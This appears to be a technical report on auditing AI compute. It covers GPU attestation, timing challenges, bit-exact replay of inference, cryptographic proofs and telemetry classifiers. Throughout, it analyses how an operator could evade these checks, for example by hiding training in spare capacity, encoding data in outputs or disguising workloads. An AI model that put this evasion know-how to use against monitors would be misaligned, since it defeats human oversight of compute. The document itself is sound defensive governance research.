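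At that moment, only the verifier and the genuine function should know c. Once the verifier has checked the time, the two sides reveal the earlier links of their chains one by one, and the GPU sends its public half, gᵇ mod p. Each link shows that the sender is still the party that began the exchange. Both sides can then calculate gᵃᵇ mod p, which an eavesdropper can't. The A100 has no hardware source of random numbers that SAGE could use for r and b, so Ivanov and colleagues let many threads write to the same memory at once and collected the unpredictable results. Generating 256 bits this way takes about 8 ms.

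From then on, the function on the GPU accepts only correctly authenticated commands. It checks the hash of the user's kernel and launches the kernel itself, so the operator cannot intervene between the check and the launch. After the kernel finishes, the verifier must repeat the challenge before trusting the GPU with more work.

### Why the checksum needed machine code

The deadline gives little assurance if an operator can run a faster version of the checksum and use the time saved to hide changes. Ivanov and colleagues therefore had to get as close as possible to the fastest code the A100 can execute. Their own machine code was about 230% faster than the same function written in PTX and fully optimised by NVIDIA's assembler.

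To write the code, the researchers worked out the encodings of the instructions and scheduling bits from NVIDIA's disassembler, much as the projects in the section on instruction sets did. They needed control over both to alternate between two of the SM's arithmetic pipelines, each of which accepts a new instruction every two cycles, and to keep dependent instructions at least four cycles apart. They did not prove that their code is the fastest possible. They mention a mathematical method that could prove this, but nobody had applied it to GPUs.

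The detection margin is small. Over 100 runs, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, so that a GPU running the unmodified code would miss it about once in 200 attempts and have to try again. They then simulated an attack by adding one no-op instruction to the 428-instruction loop. The fastest run with it took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 ms past the deadline.

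| Version of the checksum | Average time | Share of GPU's peak | Time for an AMD CPU to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Basic, with one added instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s |
| Self-modifying | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s |
| Self-modifying, with an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s |

An operator could defeat the basic version, however, by keeping an intact copy of the function in memory for the checksum to read while the GPU executes an altered copy stored elsewhere. To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues made the function rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass, using the current checksum. A copy that doesn't rewrite itself in the same way gives the wrong answer.

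But the GPU may keep using the old instruction from its cache. The researchers knew of no command on the A100 that clears the instruction cache, so they made the loop too long to fit in it, with 8,342 instructions. The SMs then often had to wait for instructions and reached only 75% of their peak, leaving 25% that an operator could try to use. Adding an inner loop restored the full 100%, but checking the answer then took over eight minutes on the AMD CPU and 39 minutes on an Intel one, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical.

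The 0.2 ms margin therefore applies to a version that an operator could defeat with a second copy of the code. Ivanov and colleagues didn't repeat the added-instruction test on either self-modifying version. SAGE shows that a checksum can detect very small changes on a modern GPU, but it doesn't yet show that a practical version is secure.

The slowdown to the user's work is easier to accept. SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of kernels that take more than 14.24 ms. The 4,096-row matrix product from the first section takes about half a millisecond on an A100 near its peak, so a workload made of such short kernels would slow down by a larger percentage. These figures exclude encryption and evidently the challenge itself. The test workload was a neural network with only two small layers.

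### What SAGE takes for granted

Ivanov and colleagues wanted to protect a machine's owner from remote attackers. They assumed that the verifier knows the GPU's model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed, because the owner or a trusted cloud provider can supply these details. In an audit, the operator may be both the owner and the suspected cheat. The extra instruction slowed the checksum by 0.7%, so a clock 1% faster than the verifier expects would hide it.

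The operator could also forward the challenge to another GPU. For GPUs in the same host, Ivanov and colleagues propose starting with the fastest and keeping each one under control while testing the next. To detect forwarding to other machines, they rely on the network delay it adds. But the basic version allows more than 2 ms above the average time, and a message can usually make a round trip across a data centre in less time. They suggest running fewer loop iterations to shorten the allowance, but that would also shorten the delay an added instruction causes, so the verifier might miss small changes or reject more honest answers.

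SAGE also makes the risky assumption that nobody exploits undocumented capabilities of the GPU, and leaves it to the manufacturer to prevent such attacks. The A100 may have unpublished registers like those that let Zhu and colleagues flush the instruction caches of older GPUs and replace a running kernel. If it does, an operator could answer the challenge honestly and replace the user's kernel afterwards. The same registers might also help SAGE, which needs a quick way to clear the instruction cache.

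Memory protection is another weak point. Ivanov and colleagues argue that even an administrator can't read the user's code and data, because CUDA and its driver offer no access to memory that a kernel allocates for itself. Yet they assume that an attacker can reach GPU memory directly from the host, without CUDA. They don't explain what would stop the attacker from reading the user's data that way.

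SAGE also can't rule out undeclared work once the user's kernel has started. A kernel that doesn't fill the chip leaves room for another to run, so Ivanov and colleagues require users to write kernels that fill it. Real inference often can't do this, and Kimpson's hidden training process ran in this kind of spare capacity.

### Tests without a trusted host

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) aim for much less than SAGE does. They try only to find out how busy the GPU is, and they allow for an operator who controls both the host and the GPU's firmware. A challenger sends tasks over a network and measures how long the answers take. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answers should arrive late.

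One task is a proof-of-work puzzle like those used in cryptocurrencies. The GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, and the only known way is to try many inputs. The hash function needs a lot of memory, which makes it inefficient to compute on other kinds of hardware.

In another task, the GPU computes a sequential function by repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large integer. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra cores can't speed up a single chain. Monfared and colleagues ran 256 chains at once on a T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA GPU. With about a million steps per chain, this took 5.216 seconds with a standard deviation of only 0.018 seconds.

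Another puzzle loads the tensor cores by multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. To check that C = AB without repeating the multiplication, the challenger can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, allowing for rounding. Five such checks need about 2,200 times fewer operations than the full product. If the vectors consist of random zeros and ones, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

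Monfared and colleagues timed each task on an otherwise idle GPU and again while language models were running on it.

| Task | GPU | Idle | With TinyLlama (2 GB) | With Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work puzzle | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s |
| Sequential function | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s |

These averages make the tests look more decisive than they are. The time to solve a proof-of-work puzzle follows an exponential distribution, because every attempt has the same chance of success. A GPU running Qwen2.5-7B averages 51.6 seconds per puzzle but would solve about 31% of puzzles in under 19 seconds. A challenger would therefore need many puzzles to draw a conclusion, and each one takes up capacity that the declared workload could use.

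The sequential function gives steadier times, but the delay does not reliably show how large the other workload is. A version of Llama 2 that occupied 12 GB raised the time to only 6.0 seconds, a smaller increase than TinyLlama caused with 2 GB. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models mainly use the tensor cores, while others also compete for the ordinary cores that run the squaring.

In the fourth test, the challenger fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later asks, at an unpredictable time, for a hash that depends on that data and a new random number. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. This delayed the answer by more than 350 ms, which was easy to detect even over a network. The test detected a 72-billion-parameter model that needed 48 GB, because the model and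 the data didn't both fit on the 96 GB GPU.

The memory test barely affected power use or the speed of the declared work, whereas the other three ran continuously and noticeably increased both power use and delay. But the memory test takes 60 GB away from the declared workload. It also leaves 36 GB unguarded, which was easily enough to hold Qwen2.5-7B, so a small training job could go undetected.

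Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators and don't claim that the tests prove correct execution or withstand a determined adversary. They set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed detections.

Another problem for an audit is that the tests compared an idle GPU with one running a model, while an auditor would usually have to distinguish declared inference from declared inference plus hidden training. The declared work alone would delay the answers to challenges by an amount that varies with the number of users. An operator could also pause the hidden work whenever a challenge arrived, unless challenges were almost continuous.

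### When the reported configuration is wrong

To set a deadline for a checksum, an auditor needs to know how fast the chip should run it. The easiest source is the chip's description of itself, which reaches the auditor through the driver. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reported that a researcher had re-enabled units that NVIDIA had disabled at the factory on one of its dies, so an auditor can't assume that a chip has only the units listed for its model. A checksum written to fill 108 streaming multiprocessors would leave any additional ones free for other work.

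The signed report offers some protection on newer GPUs because, as CENSUS notes, it covers the fuses. An auditor can also measure the chip directly. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) times how long each SM takes to read from different regions of memory, and reports that the resulting map is a stable fingerprint of an individual GPU. It uses these measurements to check that a rented GPU is still the same one and belongs to the class the customer pays for. The method needs neither administrator rights nor a key from NVIDIA, and the verifier can check the certificate without a GPU.

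Alpay and Alpay designed this for customers who run the measuring program themselves and doubt their cloud provider. An operator under audit could run a modified program or submit measurements from a different chip. The auditor would therefore have to take the first fingerprint in person and protect later measurements from tampering, for example by running them inside an attested virtual machine.

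## Re-running the work and comparing the bits

If the operator keeps the inputs and outputs of a calculation, someone can check it without watching the chip at work, by repeating it later on hardware the auditor trusts and comparing the results. The comparison is most useful when every bit has to match, because the operator then can't blame a discrepancy on rounding. But honest runs of the same model on two different chips usually disagree in the last bits. To tell such differences from cheating, the auditor needs to know exactly how each chip rounds.

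### Why the last bits differ

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ the format can represent only even integers. Suppose a program adds 16,777,216 (2²⁴), 1 and 1. If it starts with the large number, the first sum is 16,777,217, halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216. Adding the second 1 gives 16,777,216 again for the same reason. If the program adds the two ones first, it gets the correct sum, 16,777,218.

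*CertiSum* (2026) explains that a computer generally returns (a + b)(1 + δ) instead of a + b, where δ is a rounding error. For 32-bit numbers, δ is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. But a language model performs billions of additions, and doing them in a different order changes some of the results.

In the 4,096-row matrix product from the first section, each entry is a sum of 4,096 products. According to Cankaya, hardware and software each determine part of the order in which these products are added. The chip's circuits fix the order inside a single tensor-core instruction. Above that level, the kernel determines how the sum is split and how the parts are combined. cuBLAS chooses the kernel based on the matrix dimensions, the number format and the library version.

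Internal precision matters too, because tensor cores don't round after every addition. On the A100, one unit adds eight products to a running total in a single step. It shifts all nine numbers to line up with the largest, discards any bits outside a 26-bit window, and truncates the sum to the 32-bit format. If the running total is 2²⁴ and two of the products are 1, the lowest bit of the window is worth 1, so both ones are kept and the result is 16,777,218. If the window were one bit narrower, both would be lost.

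Between generations, AMD has changed how its chips add numbers. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) models the first generation of AMD's CDNA data-centre chips as rounding the exact sum once, the second as adding in pairs, and the third as aligning the numbers to a common exponent for most formats.

Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots add further differences. NVIDIA's chips approximate them with built-in tables, and Cankaya found that the results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place.

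### Recovering the arithmetic with chosen inputs

*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the arithmetic of these matrix units as undocumented. Researchers recover it by giving the chip inputs whose results depend on the detail they want to know.

A researcher can use the three numbers above to find out which products an A100 adds together. The researcher sets the running total to 2²⁴ and runs an instruction that adds 16 products, two of them equal to 1 and the rest zero. If both ones are in the same group of eight, the result is 16,777,218. If they are in different groups, the A100 loses each one when it truncates the total after that group, and the result is 16,777,216. The researcher then moves one of the ones through the other positions to see which products share a group.

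Another input shows how wide the window is. Four products of ½ in one group should raise the total by 2, but the A100 drops all four because each is too small for the window.

These tests depend on each other. On a chip with a narrower window, the ones would vanish wherever they were placed, so the first test would show nothing about the groups. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) demonstrates such dependencies and derives test inputs that work across GPU architectures. Earlier inputs, used on NVIDIA's V100, did not seem to work on every chip.

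*Numerical Behavior of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2021), by Fasi, Higham and colleagues, was an early study of this kind. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), Khattak and Mikaitis present software models of nine GPUs, including the A100, H100, H200 and B200. The models cover number formats of 8, 16 and 19 bits. Khattak and Mikaitis compared them with real chips on many random inputs and corrected the models where the results differed. Xie and colleagues cover ten GPU architectures, eight of them from NVIDIA.

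In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues try to reproduce a tensor core's results bit for bit on an ordinary CPU. They cover the operation in which the tensor core multiplies two 16 by 16 matrices in 16-bit or 8-bit formats and adds the product to a 32-bit total.

Valpey et al. (2025) described the tensor cores of the Volta, Turing and Ampere generations in formal logic that software can analyze. They used the description to compare two published algorithms and found that the newer one, designed to be more accurate, was less accurate for certain inputs. Random tests might easily have missed those inputs. Similarly, a model that matches a chip on millions of random inputs could still be wrong on a rare one.

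The order in which the software adds numbers has to be determined separately. According to *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026), the tool FPRev infers this order from compiled programs. The paper also reconstructs by hand the order used by the sum function of the Python library NumPy on an Apple M3 Max, and confirms the reconstruction bit for bit. Within each block of 128 numbers, the function keeps eight separate running totals.

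### Replaying a language model

In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Cankaya combined such findings to replay the inference of whole language models. Cankaya first checked whether a GPU gives the same result when it repeats a computation, running Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, ten times on each of seven NVIDIA GPU models. On each GPU model, all ten runs matched bit for bit.

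Two versions of the A100 also matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. The A40 and the A100 did not match, although both belong to the Ampere generation. A match can therefore narrow the hardware down to a group of products, but it can't distinguish an H100 from an H200.

The only truly random results came from atomic additions, which Cankaya traced to certain kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. One version of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one such kernel and identical results with another.

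For everything else, an exact replay requires the right records:

| What the operator must record | What Cankaya observed |
|---|---|
| GPU model | Groups of products differ from each other |
| Exact weights, in the format used | The number format has one of the largest effects |
| How the model is divided among GPUs | Placing whole layers on different GPUs changes nothing; dividing the work within a layer can change the bits |
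| Software versions and custom kernels | CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 differed by 1–5% on the A100; 12.8 and 12.9 agreed |
| Number of sequences processed together, at every step | Usually changes the bits, except with long prompts |

Most of these stay fixed for long periods. The number of sequences, called the batch size, changes constantly but adds only one integer per step to the log. If the GPU processes prompts and generates answers in the same step, the operator must also record each sequence's stage and length. The operator can store a hash of one set of numbers from the model's last layer instead of intermediate results, because almost any earlier difference would change the hash.

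The auditor can replay the work on the same type of GPU or use Cankaya's emulator, which runs on a CPU. To emulate the exponential function, Cankaya tried every 32-bit input on real hardware and stored the answers in a 4 GB table. Emulating cuBLAS required a catalogue of which kernel it selects for each matrix shape, because the choices followed no obvious pattern. In FlashAttention-2, the compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition into one FFMA instruction, which rounds once instead of twice, so an emulator that followed only the source code would have rounded incorrectly.

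Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. The emulator reproduced every intermediate value recorded from a feed-forward block, one of the model's two main building blocks, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For an attention block processing 4,000 tokens, all 71 million values matched. Cankaya also reproduced the full 36-layer model on the A100 for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. This is much stronger evidence than tests of isolated instructions, because an error in any layer would normally spread to the next.

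The emulator failed on the H100 with an input of 100 tokens. It got 37.9% of the values in one matrix product wrong because cuBLAS used a kernel from a proprietary family that Cankaya had not modelled. The result was the same with confidential computing mode on. For longer inputs, the emulator's output matched the H100's in both modes.

Two gaps matter more for an audit of a leading AI company. The first is that the emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most frontier models are of this type, although repeated runs of several of them on real GPUs agreed exactly. The second is that Cankaya tested only inference. Training uses atomic additions more often, for example in some versions of FlashAttention-3's backward pass, which calculates how the weights should change. Deterministic alternatives exist, but an auditor would have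 to require them.

### What an exact match rules out

To see what an auditor could detect without an exact match, Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 with one setting changed. The table gives the deviation during prompt processing as a multiple of the ordinary difference between the two chips. A ratio near 1 means the change is undetectable.

| Changed setting | Ratio | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|
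| Format of the stored weights | 26.7 | Yes |
| Attention software | 10.5 | Yes |
| Batch size | 1.08 | No |
| Division of the work within layers | 0.90 | No |

An auditor who accepts approximate matches could tell that an operator had used a different weight format. But if the operator added its own sequences to a batch of customers' requests, the resulting deviation would look like the normal difference between chips. Exact replay would usually detect these undeclared sequences, because they usually change the batch size enough to change the bits.

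This protection is incomplete. In Cankaya's tests, batch size had no effect on prompt processing above roughly 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results. The content of the other sequences never affected the results. Some operators also use batch-invariant kernels, which are designed to give the same result for any batch size. Cankaya points out that batch size can't be detected from the outputs of these kernels, and suggests that rules could require kernels whose outputs do reveal it. A separate process, like the hidden training in Kimpson's test, would presumably leave the bits of the declared work unchanged.

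Exact replay also limits how much data an operator can hide in a model's output. When several next words are almost equally likely, the operator can choose among them to encode data and blame the differences on rounding. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an approximate check still leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token, even if it also verifies the random numbers used to pick words. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the cluster is fully used and the operator controls every output. If the check requires exact bits and a known random seed, the operator has almost no choice of words left.

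### Recording what goes in and out

Replay depends on a complete and accurate record of the inputs and outputs, but the operator could leave out the jobs it wants to hide. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a gateway device between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The device hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions and sends the auditor only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later, the auditor picks a hash, and the operator must supply the matching prompts and answers to a separate facility, which runs the model again and checks that the output produces the same hash.

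Suppose each hash covers 150 network packets, each carrying one token, and the model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and the next with 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The facility needs both prompts to reproduce that hash.

The operator might hide messages in packet headers or timing, so the gateway overwrites free header fields with random values and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random values. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives, which proves that only hashes leave. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

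Hashes can still leak information if they cover too little text. A language model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so an auditor could hash every possible one-token message and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in a message or hashing many packets together.

They also estimated that if 100,000 Hopper GPUs sent each token in a separate 200-byte message, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28 TB hard drive, this would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimated to be under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sensible packaging and compression would greatly reduce the amount of data.

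The gateway, which nobody has built, is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre. It wouldn't prevent the work itself, and it could contain the results only if no other connection exists. An operator who controls the building might still transmit small amounts of data by radio or through the power lines. The gateway also doesn't limit secret messages sent into the data centre.

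### The cost of replaying a fleet

Exact replay may be practical for one model on one server but take too much computing and break too easily across a whole fleet. The amount of computing is the smaller problem, because the auditor can check a random sample. If an operator falsifies a share p of its records and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000, but only about a 3% chance if the operator falsifies one in 100,000.

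Cankaya calculated the computation needed for sequences of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The 3,200 checks need 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which three server CPUs could perform in a day. Emulating the rounding would raise this at least tenfold, to about 30 CPUs. Running ten times as many checks on much longer sequences would take a few thousand CPUs. In each case, the computation needed doesn't grow with the size of the fleet.

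The fragility of exact checks is harder to deal with. An exact check gives only a pass or a fail, so an honest operator who logs the wrong library version looks like a cheat. A large fleet may contain several chip types and software versions, and each new kernel can require more work on the emulator.

Some software also needs more detailed records than Cankaya's list. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts in search systems. With one program that converts numbers to 8-bit integers as it runs, an embedding changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the batch. This is normal, because the program chooses one scale for the whole batch. An auditor of such a system would have to store and replay whole batches.

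Batch-invariant kernels would simplify the records. Cankaya cites an early version that reduced throughput by about 20%, and a report in which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, claims minimal overhead for its V4 models. *CertiSum* considers a stronger measure, exact accumulation, which keeps every digit of a sum until the end and rounds once. The order of additions then makes no difference, and different chips can produce the same bits. But this would also erase the rounding errors that reveal the chip and the batch size, so an auditor has to choose between fewer accidental failures and more evidence of how the operator did the work.

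Approximate checks are much easier to deploy. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens and works across different GPUs. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or number precision without false alarms. But it tolerates reordered arithmetic, so it presumably can't detect the changes in batch size that exact replay exposes. A check like this could cover an operator's whole fleet, with exact replay used on samples from servers whose configuration the auditor knows well.

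### Proving the result cryptographically

Replay requires someone outside the operator's production system to have the model's weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, avoids this by using a cryptographic proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

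The operator publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the operator generates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the answer but reveals nothing else about the weights. An auditor needs only the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests, took about 39 minutes. One H100 then processed about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and a CPU can check it in 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one.

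Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that generating the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary prompt processing with vLLM. This is a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf, which Anthropic says needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But few operators would accept even the new proofs' GPU time for every request.

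Proving only a sample of requests could make FlashProve practical. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could generate proofs for 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens in a little over eight hours. However, the same number of exact replays would also cover much longer requests, whereas FlashProve can't handle any over 1,024 tokens.

A bigger obstacle is that FlashProve proves the output of an integer-arithmetic version of the model that chooses words deterministically. Ticong reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An operator would therefore have to serve customers the integer version or use a check that tolerates some deviations, and that tolerance would again leave room for hidden messages.

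FlashProve also verifies less than exact replay does. A valid proof shows that an answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights, whichever chip did the work. It contains no evidence about the GPU model, the batch size or other jobs on the same machine.

Anthropic proved the security properties of its protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and wrote a slow verifier in the same language. The fast verifier intended for daily use has no formal guarantee, though the two verifiers agreed on every test. Anthropic also warns that the time needed to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

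### Identifying chips from published weights

An auditor may have only a model's published weights, with no records, proofs or cooperation. On 12 November 2026, the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported that such weights can reveal the type of GPU that created them. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* summarises the report, which links six Chinese models to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

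Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers. PyTorch generates these with an algorithm called Philox, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. The GPU divides the work among many threads. In simplified form, three threads A, B and C would fill six positions with A1, B1, C1, A2, B2 and C2, while four threads would fill them with A1, B1, C1, D1, A2 and B2. The results differ from the fourth position onwards, even though the seed and the algorithm are the same.

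Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use 2,048 threads per streaming multiprocessor (SM) for large sets of weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The number of SMs therefore determines the pattern.

| SMs | Threads | GPUs | Models with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 270,336 | H100 SXM, H200, H800 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 148 | 303,104 | B200, B300 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
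| 152 | 311,296 | GB200, GB300 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

Training changes most of the initial values, but some survive. For example, a model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and a row may stay unchanged if its token never appears in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip configuration for one that reproduced these surviving values, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

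He then repeated the initialisation on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows correlated strongly, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. An H100 produced no such matches. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed to reproduce them. Searching 6 trillion combinations might match about 42 random bits by luck, far fewer than these values contain.

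DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. This test matters because the matches on real chips cover only some of the six models. For Kimi K3, DePue used a rented GB200 and 13 surviving rows.

The only alternative the researchers identified is AMD's MI300X, which an owner can configure to have 148 or 152 active units. They ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because AMD's chips produced different values. For the other five models, they consider it very unlikely but have not excluded it.

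Outside confirmation is still limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he doesn't name them. Soha cites a 14 November analysis that found that the public code lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

Even a perfect match identifies only the type of chip that initialised the weights. It doesn't show where the chip was, who owned it, how the developer got access to it, or how much of the training, if any, took place on that type of chip. Initialisation is a tiny part of the work, and a developer could do it on one rented machine and train the model elsewhere. The researchers, quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, write that their finding "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the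 training". That inference is reasonable, as a developer has little obvious reason to switch chips after initialisation. The report also estimates how many GPUs each model needed, but these figures depend on assumptions about the training, and the researchers say they aren't confident in them.

The Vanguard found no comment from the four developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, in the sources it reviewed. DeepSeek had also not responded to an earlier claim by a US official that it used Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The same official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing its model. A developer who knows about DePue's method could remove such traces quite easily, for example by overwriting the unused rows with new random numbers from a different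 type of chip.

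## Using power and telemetry as a cross-check

An exact replay can show that an operator did the declared work correctly, but not whether the same chip was also doing something else. Any other work uses electricity and memory and produces heat, and an auditor can measure these effects without reading code or seeing data. The chip reports many of them as telemetry, and a sensor on the power supply can measure some of them from outside.

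### What the vendor's counters measure

Software normally reads an NVIDIA GPU's telemetry through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). NVML's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines "GPU utilization" as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel was running. The figure doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernel used or how many operations it performed.

The A100 shows how misleading this can be. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites NVIDIA figures that put the chip's peak at 312 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 19.5 trillion for 32-bit numbers. A kernel running continuously at either rate would show 100%, although the 16-bit kernel would perform 16 times as many operations per second. A kernel that waited in a loop on one of the chip's 108 SMs would also show 100%. The corresponding figure for memory is the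 percentage of time in which the GPU was reading or writing any amount of data.

The sample period also varies by product, from a sixth of a second to one second. At the shortest period, an auditor who reads the figure once a second sees only a sixth of the GPU's activity.

In *Why the utilization from kernel activity records is not equal to GPU*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum tried to reproduce NVML's GPU utilization figure from records of when each kernel ran, but always got a lower result. Such a gap can evidently appear without hidden kernels, though an auditor who made the same comparison might attribute it to them.

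Profiling counters provide more detail because they measure activity inside the SMs. DCGM, NVIDIA's data-centre management software, has counters for tensor-core activity and for traffic between GPUs. The tensor-core counter would be near zero for the waiting kernel and high for an efficient 16-bit matrix product, so it is a much better guide to AI work. An auditor would still need the number format, among other things, to convert the counter's readings into FLOP.

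### Recognising training from nine readings

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training without profiling counters. They read nine NVML values once a second: GPU and memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data rates to and from the host. Reading these values does not measurably slow the GPU, whereas the timed challenges described earlier take up some of its capacity.

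The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training runs from 30 seconds of readings.

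The classifier was 98.2% accurate on held-out runs. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference.

These error rates would be a problem in a large data centre that does little training. In the experiment, 97.4% of the classifier's flags were correct, but most of the runs were training. If only 1% of the windows in a data centre contained training, about three flags in four would be false. An auditor could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

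The classifier also has to work on GPUs that the auditor has not studied. A classifier trained on one data-centre GPU model was usually more than 90% accurate on another. Accuracy was much lower between consumer and data-centre cards, often falling below 50% when Rahman and Tajdari trained on a consumer card and tested on a data-centre one. When they trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4% for undisguised work. An auditor should therefore collect readings from many kinds of GPU rather than rely on a cheap consumer card.

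The results were less consistent when the operator tried to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. To simulate a disguise an auditor had never seen, they left one family at a time out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy averaged 92.2% across all families but fell below 90% for five of them. Detection rates were 43–87% for the hardest disguises, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

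It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once. This is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs, which have to exchange data in characteristic patterns. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physical limits give the auditor an advantage in the long run. The backward pass of training takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token uses about three times as much energy as processing it in inference. An operator can spread this energy use over time but can't avoid it. However, this helps only if the auditor knows how many tokens the chip processed, because training on one million tokens uses about as much energy as inference on three million.

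### Detailed counters at a high cost

WAVE (Xu, Gong et al., ASPLOS 2026) uses profiling counters to check claims about a model's size. A cloud provider might charge for a large model but answer requests with a smaller one. A customer or auditor can test for this without seeing the weights, because a model's size affects how many operations its matrix kernels perform and how much data they load. The 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix from the first section contains 16.8 million weights of two bytes each, so a kernel that applies it has to load about 34 MB of weights.

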